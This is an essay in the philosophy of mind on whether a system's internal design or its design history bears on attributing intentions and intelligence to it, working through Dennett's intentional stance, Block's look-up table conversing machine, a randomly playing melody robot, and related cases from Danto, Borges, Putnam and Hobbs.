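# Does a system's design history matter when we attribute intentions to it?

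## Behaviour, internal design and design history

People explain what other people do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them, and they often explain the behaviour of animals and machines the same way. Philosophers of mind disagree about what would make these attributions true of a machine. Some think only its behaviour matters, while others think it matters how the machine works inside or how it came to exist. Two imaginary machines show where these views differ.

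In *Machine art or machine artists?*, Adam Linson describes a crude robot that generates melodies at random and has no other cognitive apparatus. One day it produces the tune of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". Linson thinks the robot cannot be quoting the song, although a person who played the same notes might be.

The other machine, from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, converses by teletype. Block supposes that programmers have written out every sensible conversation short enough to type in an hour. The machine looks for one that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It is a look-up table machine, meaning that it finds each reply in a stored list instead of working it out. Block holds that it has no intelligence at all, even though its side of the conversation may be as sensible as anyone's.

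Researchers now have a similar argument about large language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defines inflationism as the view that at least some attributions of mentality to these models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism as the denial of that view. Much depends on which mental states are at issue. One position the paper explores would permit attributions of belief and knowledge, understood in an undemanding sense, but would be much more cautious about consciousness.

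### Two senses of "intention"

In everyday English, an intention is a purpose or a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. Someone may intend to finish an essay by the end of the month, type with the further intention of writing an opening sentence, and type those words intentionally.

Philosophers also use a wider notion, intentionality, which is the power of mental states to be about things. A belief that it is raining is about the weather and a fear of dogs is about dogs, though neither is a plan to do anything. Any state that is about something is an intentional state, so an intention to act is one kind among many. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century and took it to be the mark of the mental. He was puzzled partly because the object of such a state need not exist. Cleopatra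 can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out, a reader can love Anna Karenina, who is fictional.

Whether the musical robot meant to quote the song is a question about intention in the everyday sense. With the conversing machine, people also want to know whether it believes what it types, which is a question in the wider sense. Intention in the everyday sense depends on the wider kind, because a system can't plan to quote "Rudolph" without having some state that is about "Rudolph". But a system could perhaps have states about its surroundings without ever forming a plan.

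### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Daniel Dennett (1971) approached the question through prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, he described three strategies, or stances, that someone playing chess against a computer could use to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits. Although this would work in principle, it is hopeless in practice. People mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, when one fact is enough to predict what will happen. For example, a computer that isn't plugged in will not reply.

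The design stance predicts a system's behaviour from what it is built or evolved to do, assuming that it works properly and ignoring the physical details. A player who has the program can work out the move by following its instructions. One can apply the stance at several levels, treating a computer as a set of strategy-generators, of multipliers and dividers, or of transistors. It also suits living things, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to produce denser foliage. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) later used an alarm clock as the example. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the dial no longer helps, and predicting what the clock will do requires the physical stance.

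By 1971 the best chess programs had grown too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The remaining option was to take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational opponent. The player asks what the most rational move would be, given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules of the game and the information it has about the board. The computer may also have information about the player, and if she thinks it has registered her weakness for exchanging knights for bishops, she will expect different moves from it. Dennett added that having information in this sense takes more than storing it, since a man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read does not have the information in it in the way a chess player has information about the position. That remark alone implies that storing a list of replies is not enough for having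 beliefs.

Predicting the machine's moves takes less work from the design stance than from the physical stance, and less still from the intentional stance, but each step adds a way for the prediction to fail. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and also whenever the design is not the best possible, because the player has assumed that the machine will find the rational move. The same person can switch between stances, using the intentional stance as an opponent, the design stance when rewriting the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

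An intentional system, in Dennett's usage, is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that one can explain and predict such a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. He thought it made no difference to the calculation whether one called the things ascribed beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". The class is very large. *The expressive stance* (Linson, 2013) quotes Dennett's warning that the definition is "bland", and his readiness to count a tree as a negligible intentional system rather than draw a line above which such descriptions become objectively true.

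Ten years later Dennett made the much stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He raised an obvious objection himself. We could attribute to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there above all else. The stance would then correctly predict that the lectern will not move. Dennett answered that everyone already knew this and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit, so the stance adds no predictive power. On his account, anyone can adopt the stance toward anything, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

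The definition does not refer to a system's origin. Dennett said explicitly in 1971 that we treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what they are made of or where they came from.

### Performance, disposition and mechanism

"Behaviour" can mean what a system did on one occasion, such as playing a tune or producing a transcript, or everything it is disposed to do. Block describes these dispositions, to a first approximation, as a possibly endless list of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". The list includes inputs that nobody will ever try. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, which no finite set of observations can establish on its own.

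A system can perform well on one occasion without being disposed to perform well in general. Block's example is a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, which imitates a psychiatrist. It scans each sentence for key words in order of rank. "Father" outranks "everybody", so a user who types that her father is afraid of everybody gets one of the stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. But it rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore what it can do. The musical robot is a more extreme case. It is disposed to play any melody, so the fact that it played "Rudolph" doesn't help predict what it will play next.

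Some philosophers think dispositions are all that belief requires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes one of them, Robert Stalnaker, for whom believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, and the rest of what one believes, were true. This requires more than a good performance, because it concerns what the system would do in circumstances that may never arise. It places no direct condition on the system's internal workings.

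A system's mechanism is whatever turns its inputs into outputs. Block uses the term "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the mechanism that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave equivalently even though one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. Psychologism requires only that some mechanisms disqualify a system from being intelligent, and it can accept many different others. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as people do but whose minds work differently. For example, one of the two species might draw inferences directly from sentences of its ordinary language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Block says it would be chauvinism to deny the Martians intelligence because of such a difference.

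A system's mechanism determines its dispositions, and its dispositions determine, chance aside, what it does on a given occasion. Inferring dispositions from behaviour is insecure, as is inferring a mechanism from dispositions, and people make both inferences at once more often than they notice. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises such reasoning in research on language models. In one study, experimenters showed models transcripts of interactions and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered with better than chance accuracy, and the experimenters called the result "evaluation awareness". But the study measured only how well the models classified transcripts when asked. It would take further evidence to show that they have a standing awareness that affects what they do when nobody asks.

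### Internal design and design history

The word "design" can likewise mean either how a thing works or how a person or process came to make it that way. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, find both meanings in Dennett's design stance. Dennett sometimes treats the designer's intentions as irrelevant, so that an old flat-iron bought to prop a door open is a doorstop, whatever its maker intended. Elsewhere he predicts the chess computer's behaviour from how its programmers designed it, and calls "Mother Nature" the designer of organisms. Vermaas and colleagues propose splitting the stance into one version that assigns functions to parts and another that also assumes a rational agent planned them.

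The same distinction is useful when we attribute intentions. A system's internal design is how it now works inside (the mechanism discussed above). Its design history is how it came to have that design, whether by engineering, evolution, learning or chance. Aaron Sloman complained in 1988 that the intentional stance pays no regard to how an agent is designed, "whether by evolution or engineers", and he could have meant either its internal design or its design history.

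Internal design and design history can vary independently. In principle, engineers could build a given mechanism, selection could produce it over many generations, or particles could fall into the same arrangement by luck. In a footnote, Block imagines a cosmic accident producing the look-up table machine without programmers. He concludes that it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Similar histories can also lead to different mechanisms. The Martian story, for example, is consistent with both species having evolved.

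Most of the comparisons that people find persuasive change both the internal design and the design history. A songwriter, unlike the random robot, grew up among songs and has a brain that can remember and compare them. A human talker produces her replies by a different process from the look-up table machine, and no team of programmers thought of them first. A strong intuition about either pair is therefore poor evidence about which difference matters. Block's accident is a better test because it changes the design history and keeps the internal design the same.

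### Evidence and constitution

A fact has evidential bearing on an attribution if it makes the attribution more or less likely to be true, and constitutive bearing if it is part of what makes the attribution true. For example, a receipt showing that a painter sold a canvas has evidential bearing on the attribution of the canvas to her, because it makes it more likely that she painted it. The fact that she painted it has constitutive bearing.

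In this example, a thing's history is part of what makes it what it is, and the philosopher Arthur Danto thought the same was true of much about art. Linson borrows Danto's imaginary exhibition of identical red squares, in which one is a historical painting, another a landscape, and another an object that nobody made as art. The squares differ in where they came from. It does not follow that history is also part of what makes something a belief or an intention.

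A system's design history can be evidence about its intentions. Dennett imagines travellers who find things on a distant planet moving about, multiplying and apparently reacting to their surroundings. If the travellers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work, they can expect the creatures to respond to common events in ways that favour survival, and can begin ascribing beliefs and desires on that basis. Selection is a reason to expect the intentional stance to succeed, but the attribution depends on the success itself.

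Facts about internal design can be evidence too. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops treating the games as a sign of Jones's talent, and needs no theory of what talent is to do so.

A constitutive fact normally serves as evidence once someone discovers it, but much evidence is not constitutive. Showing that people consult a system's history, or even that they are wise to, therefore doesn't settle whether that history is constitutive. A cleaner test is to hold other things fixed. If two systems are behaviourally equivalent but differ in their intentional states because they work differently, internal design is constitutive. If they also share a mechanism and their intentional states differ only because of their pasts, design history is constitutive. Their present surroundings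 must match too, because these can affect what a system's states are about. Dennett observes that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to one, and its states would then be about something different even though the mechanism was the same.

| | Evidential bearing | Constitutive bearing |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal design** | Does learning how a system works make it more or less likely that an attribution is true? | Could two behaviourally equivalent systems differ in their intentional states because they work differently inside? |
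| **Design history** | Does learning how a system came to work as it does make an attribution more or less likely to be true? | Could two systems with the same mechanism and surroundings differ in their intentional states because of their pasts? |

The answers need not match. In his 1971 remarks, Dennett treats history as evidence for attributing intentions, but not as part of what makes the attribution correct. Block gives internal design a constitutive role, and the footnote about the cosmic accident does not rule out such a role for history. If a look-up table machine lacks intelligence however it arose, then a good history cannot make up for a bad mechanism. The footnote does not address whether a good mechanism would be enough without the right history, for example in an exact duplicate of a person that came about by accident.

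## A melody produced by chance

The musical robot is part of a longer comparison that Linson based on an example of Dennett's. Dennett imagined the discovery of an unknown Bach piece that opens with the same notes as "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". Listeners today couldn't help thinking of the reindeer, whereas listeners in eighteenth-century Leipzig, who had never heard the song, would have heard the piece differently. Dennett was interested in the listeners, but Linson asks whether Bach would have been referring to "Rudolph", as musicians do when they quote a familiar tune in a solo.

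Obviously not, because nobody had written the song yet. Linson then supposes that the random robot happens to produce the tune as well. It isn't referring to "Rudolph" either, but we know this for a different reason. In Bach's case we know it from the dates, and in the robot's case from how it works. Linson sets aside the philosophical debate about reference and offers the case as an illustration. Spelled out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

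1. Bach's opening, the opening of the song and the robot's melody have the same notes.
2. A player refers to a song only if some state of the player that is about the song helps to produce the notes.
3. Bach died long before anyone wrote "Rudolph", so he had no state that was about it.
4. The robot picks notes at random and has no other cognitive apparatus, so it has no state that is about any song.
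5. Therefore neither Bach nor the robot is referring to "Rudolph".
6. A musician who knows the song could refer to it by playing those notes, so the notes alone don't settle whether a player is referring to it.

Premise 3 is about history and premise 4 is about mechanism. Linson does not state premise 2, but without something like it, neither the dates nor the random mechanism would rule out a reference.

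Bach differs from the robot because he meant to write a melody. Linson thinks he probably had musical reasons much like those of the song's composer, since the two shared a human cognitive architecture and had fairly similar social experiences. The only intention Bach lacks is the intention to refer to "Rudolph", because he died before it was written. The robot has no intentions at all, and a different history would not give it any. Even if it spent all December in a shop that plays "Rudolph", it would not refer to the song, because nothing in the shop affects which notes it picks. Who built the robot doesn't matter either, since Premise 4 would be just as true of one that was assembled by accident.

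So design history is part of the argument only with Bach, who never had the chance to learn the tune. By premise 2, this matters because it left him without any state about the song. Since Bach had neither contact with the song nor a state about it, we can't tell from his case whether someone could have such a state without contact.

### Identical works with different pasts

Linson also makes the stronger claim that the robot's melody is a different piece of music from Bach's and from the song, even though all three sound alike. This claim comes from Danto's *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), the source of the exhibition of identical red squares. Danto argues that a viewer who learns she was wrong about a work's origin may have to revise her opinion of it completely, and may find that it isn't the work she thought it was.

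Danto took another example from "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Menard, a twentieth-century writer, wants to produce pages that match *Don Quixote* word for word, without copying them. His first plan is to become Cervantes by learning Spanish, returning to Catholicism, fighting the Turks and forgetting European history from 1602 to 1918. He rejects this as too easy and decides to reach the same text through his own experiences. The narrator, a critic, then compares a sentence by Cervantes with Menard's identical sentence and finds Menard's version "almost infinitely richer". The critic is a comic figure, but he has a point, because Spanish that was ordinary for Cervantes would be archaic in Menard, and Menard could allude to events from the three centuries since Cervantes.

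Borges's two writers are both human, so his example changes the history but keeps the general kind of mechanism the same. To show that mechanism matters too, Linson turns to Danto's fugue-writing machine, which "ground fugues out like sausages". Danto says the machine's user would have a very different relationship to its fugues than Bach had to his. Linson concludes that Danto would probably agree that cognitive architecture matters, though Danto never discusses it. Linson may be reading too much into the remark, which is about the machine's user, not what goes on inside the machine.

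These examples can't establish that intentions depend on origins. Menard's text differs from Cervantes's largely because Menard was trying to do something different, so anyone who uses the story as evidence already assumes that the two men had different intentions.

### An ant, a wave and a calculator

Philosophers and literary critics have used other accidents to make related points. Hilary Putnam, in *Brains in a vat*, describes an ant whose trail in the sand happens to form a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say on reflection that the ant has not depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict him. Putnam's wider argument relies on a causal constraint on reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states this constraint as follows: a term refers to an object only if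 there is an appropriate causal connection between the two.

The ant has had no contact with Churchill and presumably couldn't intend a portrait of anyone, so the example doesn't show which lack matters. Linson compares Bach, who could form intentions but had no contact with "Rudolph", with the robot in the shop, which is surrounded by "Rudolph" but can't form intentions. Neither refers to the song, so either lack is enough to rule out a reference.

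In "Against Theory" (1982), the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a wave that recedes from a beach and leaves a poem by Wordsworth in the sand. Anyone who sees this must conclude either that some agent wrote the poem, perhaps the sea itself or the poet's ghost, or that the marks are a coincidence. If they are a coincidence, Knapp and Michaels say, they only resemble words and mean nothing. According to Pettersson, Knapp and Michaels apparently took their cue from P. D. Juhl, who two years earlier had discussed texts typed by a monkey or worn into a rock by erosion.

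Hobbs (1988), in *Against Confusion*, came to the poem from research on how computers might interpret text, and he had the opposite intuition. He thought the marks would be words and would mean something, because otherwise nobody would find the event remarkable. But he thought the example was too implausible for anyone's intuition about it to be worth much, so he turned to ordinary cases. The *New York Times* once printed that the spacecraft Pioneer 10 carried a "plague" designed to show where its journey began. Readers enjoy the misprint because they understand a sentence that nobody intended. And if Hobbs types 1129.35 − 959.47 into a pocket calculator, it displays 169.88. The manufacturer almost certainly never considered that sum, and Hobbs thinks attributing an intention to the calculator would trivialise the notion of intention. Yet the number means something, and he might enter it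 on his tax return.

He was less generous to a program that generates random sequences of English words. He said it is reasonable to deny that the output is a text at all. In his view, someone who finds a poem in it is playing, as people do when they see a dog in a cloud, and nobody would believe that Ronald Reagan was a communist because the program produced that sentence. This is hard to reconcile with his view of the wave, which also produces words by chance. But there is a good reason to treat the program differently from the calculator, since the calculator's answer depends on the sum, whereas nothing about Reagan affected the program's output.

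Critics still argue about the wave. In *What if?*, Bewes replies to a December 2025 essay by Michaels and maintains that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. The two sides dispute whether the marks mean anything, but neither thinks that an ordinary wave meant anything by them. So someone can agree with Hobbs about the wave, and say that the robot played the tune of "Rudolph", while denying that the robot referred to the song.

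### What the notes tell a listener

Suppose the robot chooses each note from the twelve pitches of the octave with equal probability, and that rhythm doesn't matter. There are 12^7 = 35,831,808 possible sequences of seven notes, so the opening of "Rudolph" will come up on average once in that many tries. At one try every ten seconds, day and night, this would take a little over eleven years. But some other famous tune might have surprised a listener just as much. If there are a thousand such tunes with different openings, the robot will play one of them about once in 35,832 tries, or roughly every four days.

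A listener who hears only the seven notes has good reason to think that the player knows the song. Suppose she starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the player means to play "Rudolph", and otherwise assumes that the notes are random. Ignoring mistakes, a player who meant to play it would be certain to produce these notes, while a random generator would produce them once in 35.8 million tries. After hearing them, she should think it about 36 times as likely that the player meant to play the song as that the notes were random. Her reasoning is correct, even though she is wrong about the robot. If she then opens the robot and finds only a random generator, she should entirely give up the idea that it meant to play the song, however well the notes match.

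Scholars make a similar inference when they attribute a piece to a composer. In November 2025, musicians in Leipzig performed two old chaconnes as newly identified works by Bach. CounterPunch's *New Bach, Old Doubts* (2025) points out that, whatever the archives contain, the attribution ultimately relies on judgments about the music's style and quality. Such evidence can favour Bach over another composer because composers have habits that recur from piece to piece, which the robot does not.

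Once the robot has played seven notes of "Rudolph", the probability that the eighth also matches is still 1/12, and the probability that the next five all match is one in 248,832. A person playing the song would get nearly all of them right. Anyone who supposes that the robot is trying to play "Rudolph" will be wrong about the next note eleven times out of twelve, so that supposition would fail Dennett's test of predictive success without anyone having to look inside the robot. Linson's robot shows that a single performance isn't enough to attribute an intention, but it doesn't show that we need to know about the mechanism, because listening for longer would also have shown that the robot wasn't trying to play the song.

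It makes no difference whether the notes are random in the strict sense. Linson mentions Dennett's distinction between a sequence that merely has no pattern, which is what computer scientists usually mean by "random", and one that the laws of physics leave undetermined. If the robot's notes were only patternless, someone who knew the state of its program could use that state to predict every note, but supposing that the robot wanted to play "Rudolph" would still not help her.

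### The expressive stance

In the same paper, *The expressive stance*, Linson argues that the intentional stance leaves out something that matters in art. Dennett had considered a shopper who takes one of several identical soup cans, all equally easy to reach. It is rational to take a can, but there's no reason to take that particular one, and Dennett sees nothing further to explain. Linson compares the shopper with a bebop soloist. The harmony, style, instrument and player's body rule out many notes, but at a given moment two might work equally well. From the intentional stance, the choice between them is as meaningless as the choice of can.

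Linson finds this unsatisfactory and quotes an interview from about 1964 with the saxophonist Eric Dolphy. The interviewer, Leonard Feather, asked what limited Dolphy's playing if he didn't follow the chords. Dolphy answered that he could play any note he could hear. He had known about this way of playing for some time before he could do it, and he denied running notes at random.

Linson uses the term "expressive stance" for interpreting such small choices against the background of the artist's whole life. On this view, if two musicians played the same note in the same circumstances, its significance would differ because they are different people. Interpreting a work this way requires information about where it came from, but not access to the artist's private thoughts, and the artist's own interpretation has no special authority. At an exhibition in Kassel in 1997, visitors saw an abandoned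 railway track overgrown with weeds. They could interpret the weeds as art only once they learned that the artist Lois Weinberger had planted some of them, choosing a fast-growing foreign kind that could overrun the native plants.

An interpretation of this kind is much harder to check than a prediction made from the intentional stance. If Dolphy had played the other note, a critic could have connected that note to his life just as easily. Linson accepts that evidence can overturn an expressive interpretation, for example if a viewer discovers that a machine made the painting she admired. But that evidence is about who or what made the work, and it doesn't support Linson's starting assumption that the choice between two equally good notes has any meaning.

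The random robot has no life that could help anyone interpret its notes. In *Machine art or machine artists?*, Linson concludes that if people treat the output of such machines as art, it is the designers' art. When the designers decided that the machine was ready for the public, they also decided that whatever it made could count as a work. If the machine has an internal "critic" that rejects some of its output, the designers chose the critic's standards too. They therefore bear "aesthetic responsibility" for works they couldn't foresee, and these works express the designers rather than the machine.

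Hobbs gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks the programmer of a random word generator is too distant from the output to be its author, since the words might come from a file the programmer never looked at and the random numbers from somebody else's code. Linson could accept that and still hold the designers responsible for releasing the machine, because responsibility may not require authorship. But the claim about expression is weaker in the case of "Rudolph", since the robot's designers may never have heard the song. Their decision to exhibit a machine that plays at random may express something about them, but the melody it happened to play does not.

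The claim is more plausible for a machine whose designers gave it some of their own taste. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird wrote a program that improvises jazz bass lines. At each step, fixed rules produce a set of acceptable notes and a random number generator picks one. Elton (1993), in *Towards Artificial Creativity*, observes that Johnson-Laird did the real evaluating in advance, when he wrote and revised the rules. Suppose a similar program for melodies allowed three notes at each step, and the opening of "Rudolph" obeyed its rules. The program would produce that opening once in 3^7 = 2,187 tries instead of once in 35.8 million, and the whole improvement would come from the programmer's knowledge of melodies.

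Linson thinks that a robot, rather than its designers, could be the artist if it were a person. If a robot talked convincingly about its childhood, we would need to find out whether it actually grew up among people or was switched on for the first time today with a program that makes up childhood stories. We would also need to know whether its cognitive architecture can support experience, judgment and reflection, or is as crude as a look-up table. Linson describes the answers as evidence that would make us more or less justified in treating the robot as our equal. In the terms used here, he treats design history as evidential when the question is whether the robot is a person. He treats it as constitutive of what the robot's works are, because he thinks that otherwise identical works can differ in their origins.

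### Chance in the hands of artists

People also use chance on purpose. Elton retells a story about Hans Arp, an early twentieth-century Dada artist, who tore up a drawing he was unhappy with and dropped the pieces on his studio floor. Later he noticed the pattern they had made, thought it had the expressive power he had been trying for, and pasted them down as they lay. The musician Brian Eno sets up systems of delay loops and electronic effects that can generate whole pieces with very little intervention. He and the artist Peter Schmidt also published a pack of cards with a cryptic piece of advice on each, and musicians who are stuck draw one at random. Eno has estimated that he makes a hundred times as much music as he releases.

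Chance played a large part in this work, but nobody doubts that Arp and Eno meant something by it. Elton explains this by dividing creativity into generation and evaluation, and arguing that evaluation matters more. A remark that is witty by accident isn't creative, but the speaker may notice how good it is and save it to use creatively later. Elton thinks Arp's scraps similarly became expressive when Arp chose to make an artwork of them.

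The same could happen with the robot. If a woman listens to its melodies for years, recognises "Rudolph" when it finally comes up and plays the recording at a Christmas party, she is referring to the song. Her choice also makes the output predictable. Suppose she keeps only eight-note melodies that match the openings of songs she knows, and only one of these songs begins with the first seven notes of "Rudolph". Then any recording she keeps that starts with those seven notes will also have the right eighth note. The robot still had only a one in twelve chance of playing that note, but she threw away the melodies in which it played something else. Her knowledge of the song explains the result, and she need not have designed the robot. This is a problem for Linson's claim that the people a machine's art expresses are its designers.

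Elton also imagines a Bach who was tone-deaf. He researched the psychology of music, tested pieces on other people, and worked out a formula for good composition in several genres. When he couldn't publish the theory, he filled in the formula's free variables by throwing dice and passed off the results as his own compositions. Audiences loved them. Elton concludes that this man was an excellent psychologist but not musically creative, because he never exercised musical judgment. Elton adds that we might be willing to call him creative if he had discarded some of the pieces.

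This Bach has a human brain and a human upbringing, and he decides when his works are ready for the public. By Linson's standard they ought to express him, and perhaps they do express his ambition or his frustration. But no musical idea of his explains why one note follows another. Linson's phrase "cognitive architecture" is therefore too broad for judging a particular performance, because a performer can have a mind that forms intentions even when a different process chose the notes. Unlike the robot, the tone-deaf Bach doesn't depend on luck. The formula makes it very likely that his next piece will be good too, so listening for longer would not expose him.

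## A conversation produced from a look-up table

Elton's tone-deaf Bach would keep producing good pieces indefinitely. Ned Block designed his conversing machine to be reliable in the same way. It has a sensible answer ready for whatever the other party types, so its success isn't luck, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster.

Block was arguing against defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thought passing this test was too crude a definition of intelligence, so he improved it before attacking it. A machine might pass by fluke, or an intelligent one might fail for some irrelevant reason, so he replaced passing with a disposition to pass. Some judges would reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish"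 style, and others are as easy to fool as the people who confided in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Block therefore dropped the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists could say in their own terms what makes a reply "sensible".

Block's last change to the definition was to replace the disposition with a capacity. Critics of behaviourism had already described people whose mental states don't match their dispositions. Hilary Putnam, for example, imagined "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. Similarly, a clever woman who has decided to act stupid isn't disposed to reply sensibly, but she still has the capacity to. The reverse pretence looks impossible, since anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would surely have to be intelligent. The resulting definition, which Block set out to refute, identifies intelligence,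 or at least conversational intelligence, with the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people.

### How the machine works

Block calls a string of sentences "typable" if a human typist could type it in an hour or less. There are finitely many such strings, because the number of keys and the number of keystrokes possible in an hour are both limited. Some of the strings read as conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list these and record them on tape. To make the replies convincing, Block suggests, the programmers might imagine how his Aunt Bertha would answer questions over a teletype.

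If several recorded strings match the exchange so far, the machine picks one at random and types that string's next sentence. In a smaller version, the programmers write only one reply to each possible remark. The conversations then form a tree, and the machine follows the branch that matches the interrogator's remarks.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) gives an example of a branch in which the judge says that it's sunny and the stored reply is that the forecast was for rain. If the judge then admits to lying about the weather, the next reply is "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" The machine produces this reply only by matching strings of characters, though it looks like quick thinking.

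Block's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine could in principle store a sensible reply to every sequence of remarks that fits into an hour.
3. That machine would have the capacity.
4. It would have no intelligence, because all it does is search a list and copy out the next line.
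5. Therefore the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.
6. A person with the same capacity is intelligent, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The last step is to establish psychologism. Block admits that the story doesn't quite do this under his original definition, because a machine that always replies sensibly need not reply exactly as any real person would. He therefore has the programmers use a psychological theory to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. The machine and the aunt are then behaviourally equivalent for the length of the test.

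Typing isn't essential either. Suppose a Martian's eyes transmit pictures made of black and white dots, as in a newspaper photograph. The number of possible pictures of a given grain is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence, and a robot that used the list would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation.

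Most of the disagreement is about step 4. According to McDermott, almost everyone who hears the argument accepts its conclusion, but Block still needs to explain what the machine is missing. Block says it lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more but doesn't think he has to, since a critic with no better definition of life could still reject one that implied paper clips are alive.

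### Whose intelligence a reply displays

Block also says that all the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. He does not think this is true of every machine that people build. Engineers would presumably make an intelligent machine by giving it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own, just as a woman's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it. With the look-up table, someone has already thought of each reply. If the machine answers a remark with a clever pun, one of the programmers put that pun after that remark and deserves the credit for it. McDermott points out that a game-playing program, by contrast, may find a forced win by looking further ahead than its programmer ever could, so the programmer never had the thought.

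A two-way radio also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but nobody attributes those replies to the radio. Block accepts that his machine, like the radio, passes on someone else's intelligence. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear each question before answering it, whereas the programmers finished their work before the interrogator typed anything. Unlike the radio, the machine has its own capacity to answer questions. If it didn't, it wouldn't be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence as a capacity.

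Block uses Jones, the man who copied one grandmaster's moves against another, to answer the charge that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He says the ordinary concept already allows for performances that mislead because they merely echo someone else's intelligence. But the example supports a weaker claim than step 4. Jones can think, and discovering his method only removes a reason to believe that he is brilliant at chess. Likewise, if the machine's replies are echoes, we lose a reason to believe that it is intelligent, but we don't gain a reason to believe that it isn't. To argue that it isn't, Block relies on how elementary its processing is.

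Block concludes that only "a partly etiological notion of intelligent behavior" will do. Etiology is causal origin, and a stored pun has both a recent origin and a remote one. The machine has just matched some strings and copied out the line that followed, but a programmer thought of the pun and typed it in years earlier. Block uses the phrase when separating behaviour that reflects a machine's own intelligence from behaviour that reflects only its programmers', which suggests that he means the remote origin. But when he later writes of "internal etiology", he is discussing a rule about how much searching a system may do, which has nothing to do with who built it.

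The phrase probably covers both the history of the table and the internal design of the machine. We need the history to work out who deserves credit for the pun, but on Block's view we need to know only the internal design to judge whether the machine is intelligent. His argument against behaviourism depends on the internal design alone, so the cosmic accident made no difference to his verdict.

### Could the fault lie in what the machine types?

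Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He therefore thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism, and he cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. If Ben-Yami is right, someone who knew enough about the machine's behaviour could tell that it wasn't intelligent without looking inside it.

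This reply requires a fault that programmers couldn't remove by improving the table, but they could fix the most obvious ones. The machine can't discuss this morning's news, but Block observes that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, and the programmers could update the tape. Answering everything at the same speed might also give the machine away, since, as McDermott notes, Aunt Bertha would probably need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Programmers could fix this by storing a time with every character of every reply. In the tree version, the machine gives the same answers whenever a judge makes the same remarks, so two judges who compared notes might catch it. But McDermott points out that any physical system would do this if it could be reset to its original state after an hour.

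A more promising candidate for a behavioural difference is that the machine has no replies left when the hour is over. Block replies that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. Someone might answer that people stop for irrelevant reasons, such as death and boredom, and that without these a person could presumably go on for ever, unlike the table. That may well be true, and it is the best behavioural difference available. Block responds that describing it requires saying which of a person's mechanisms produce the conversation and which merely interfere, and a strict behaviourist isn't entitled to talk about mechanisms.

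The time limit is a weak basis for denying intelligence. A woman who will die in an hour is intelligent until then. A behaviourist may reply that she, unlike the machine, would have carried on talking had she lived, but this again relies on distinguishing the mechanisms that produce her conversation from the events that stop it. Ben-Yami is right that a machine with an obvious conversational defect would prove nothing about mechanisms. But Block can stipulate that the table matches an hour of Aunt Bertha exactly, including her mistakes and her ignorance of the news, so that any defect in the machine's conversation during that hour is also in hers.

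### Three tables with the same entries

Suppose three look-up table machines have the same mechanism and the same entries. Programmers wrote the entries of the first. The second holds a record of what a real person, Alice, would say, and the third acquired its entries by chance.

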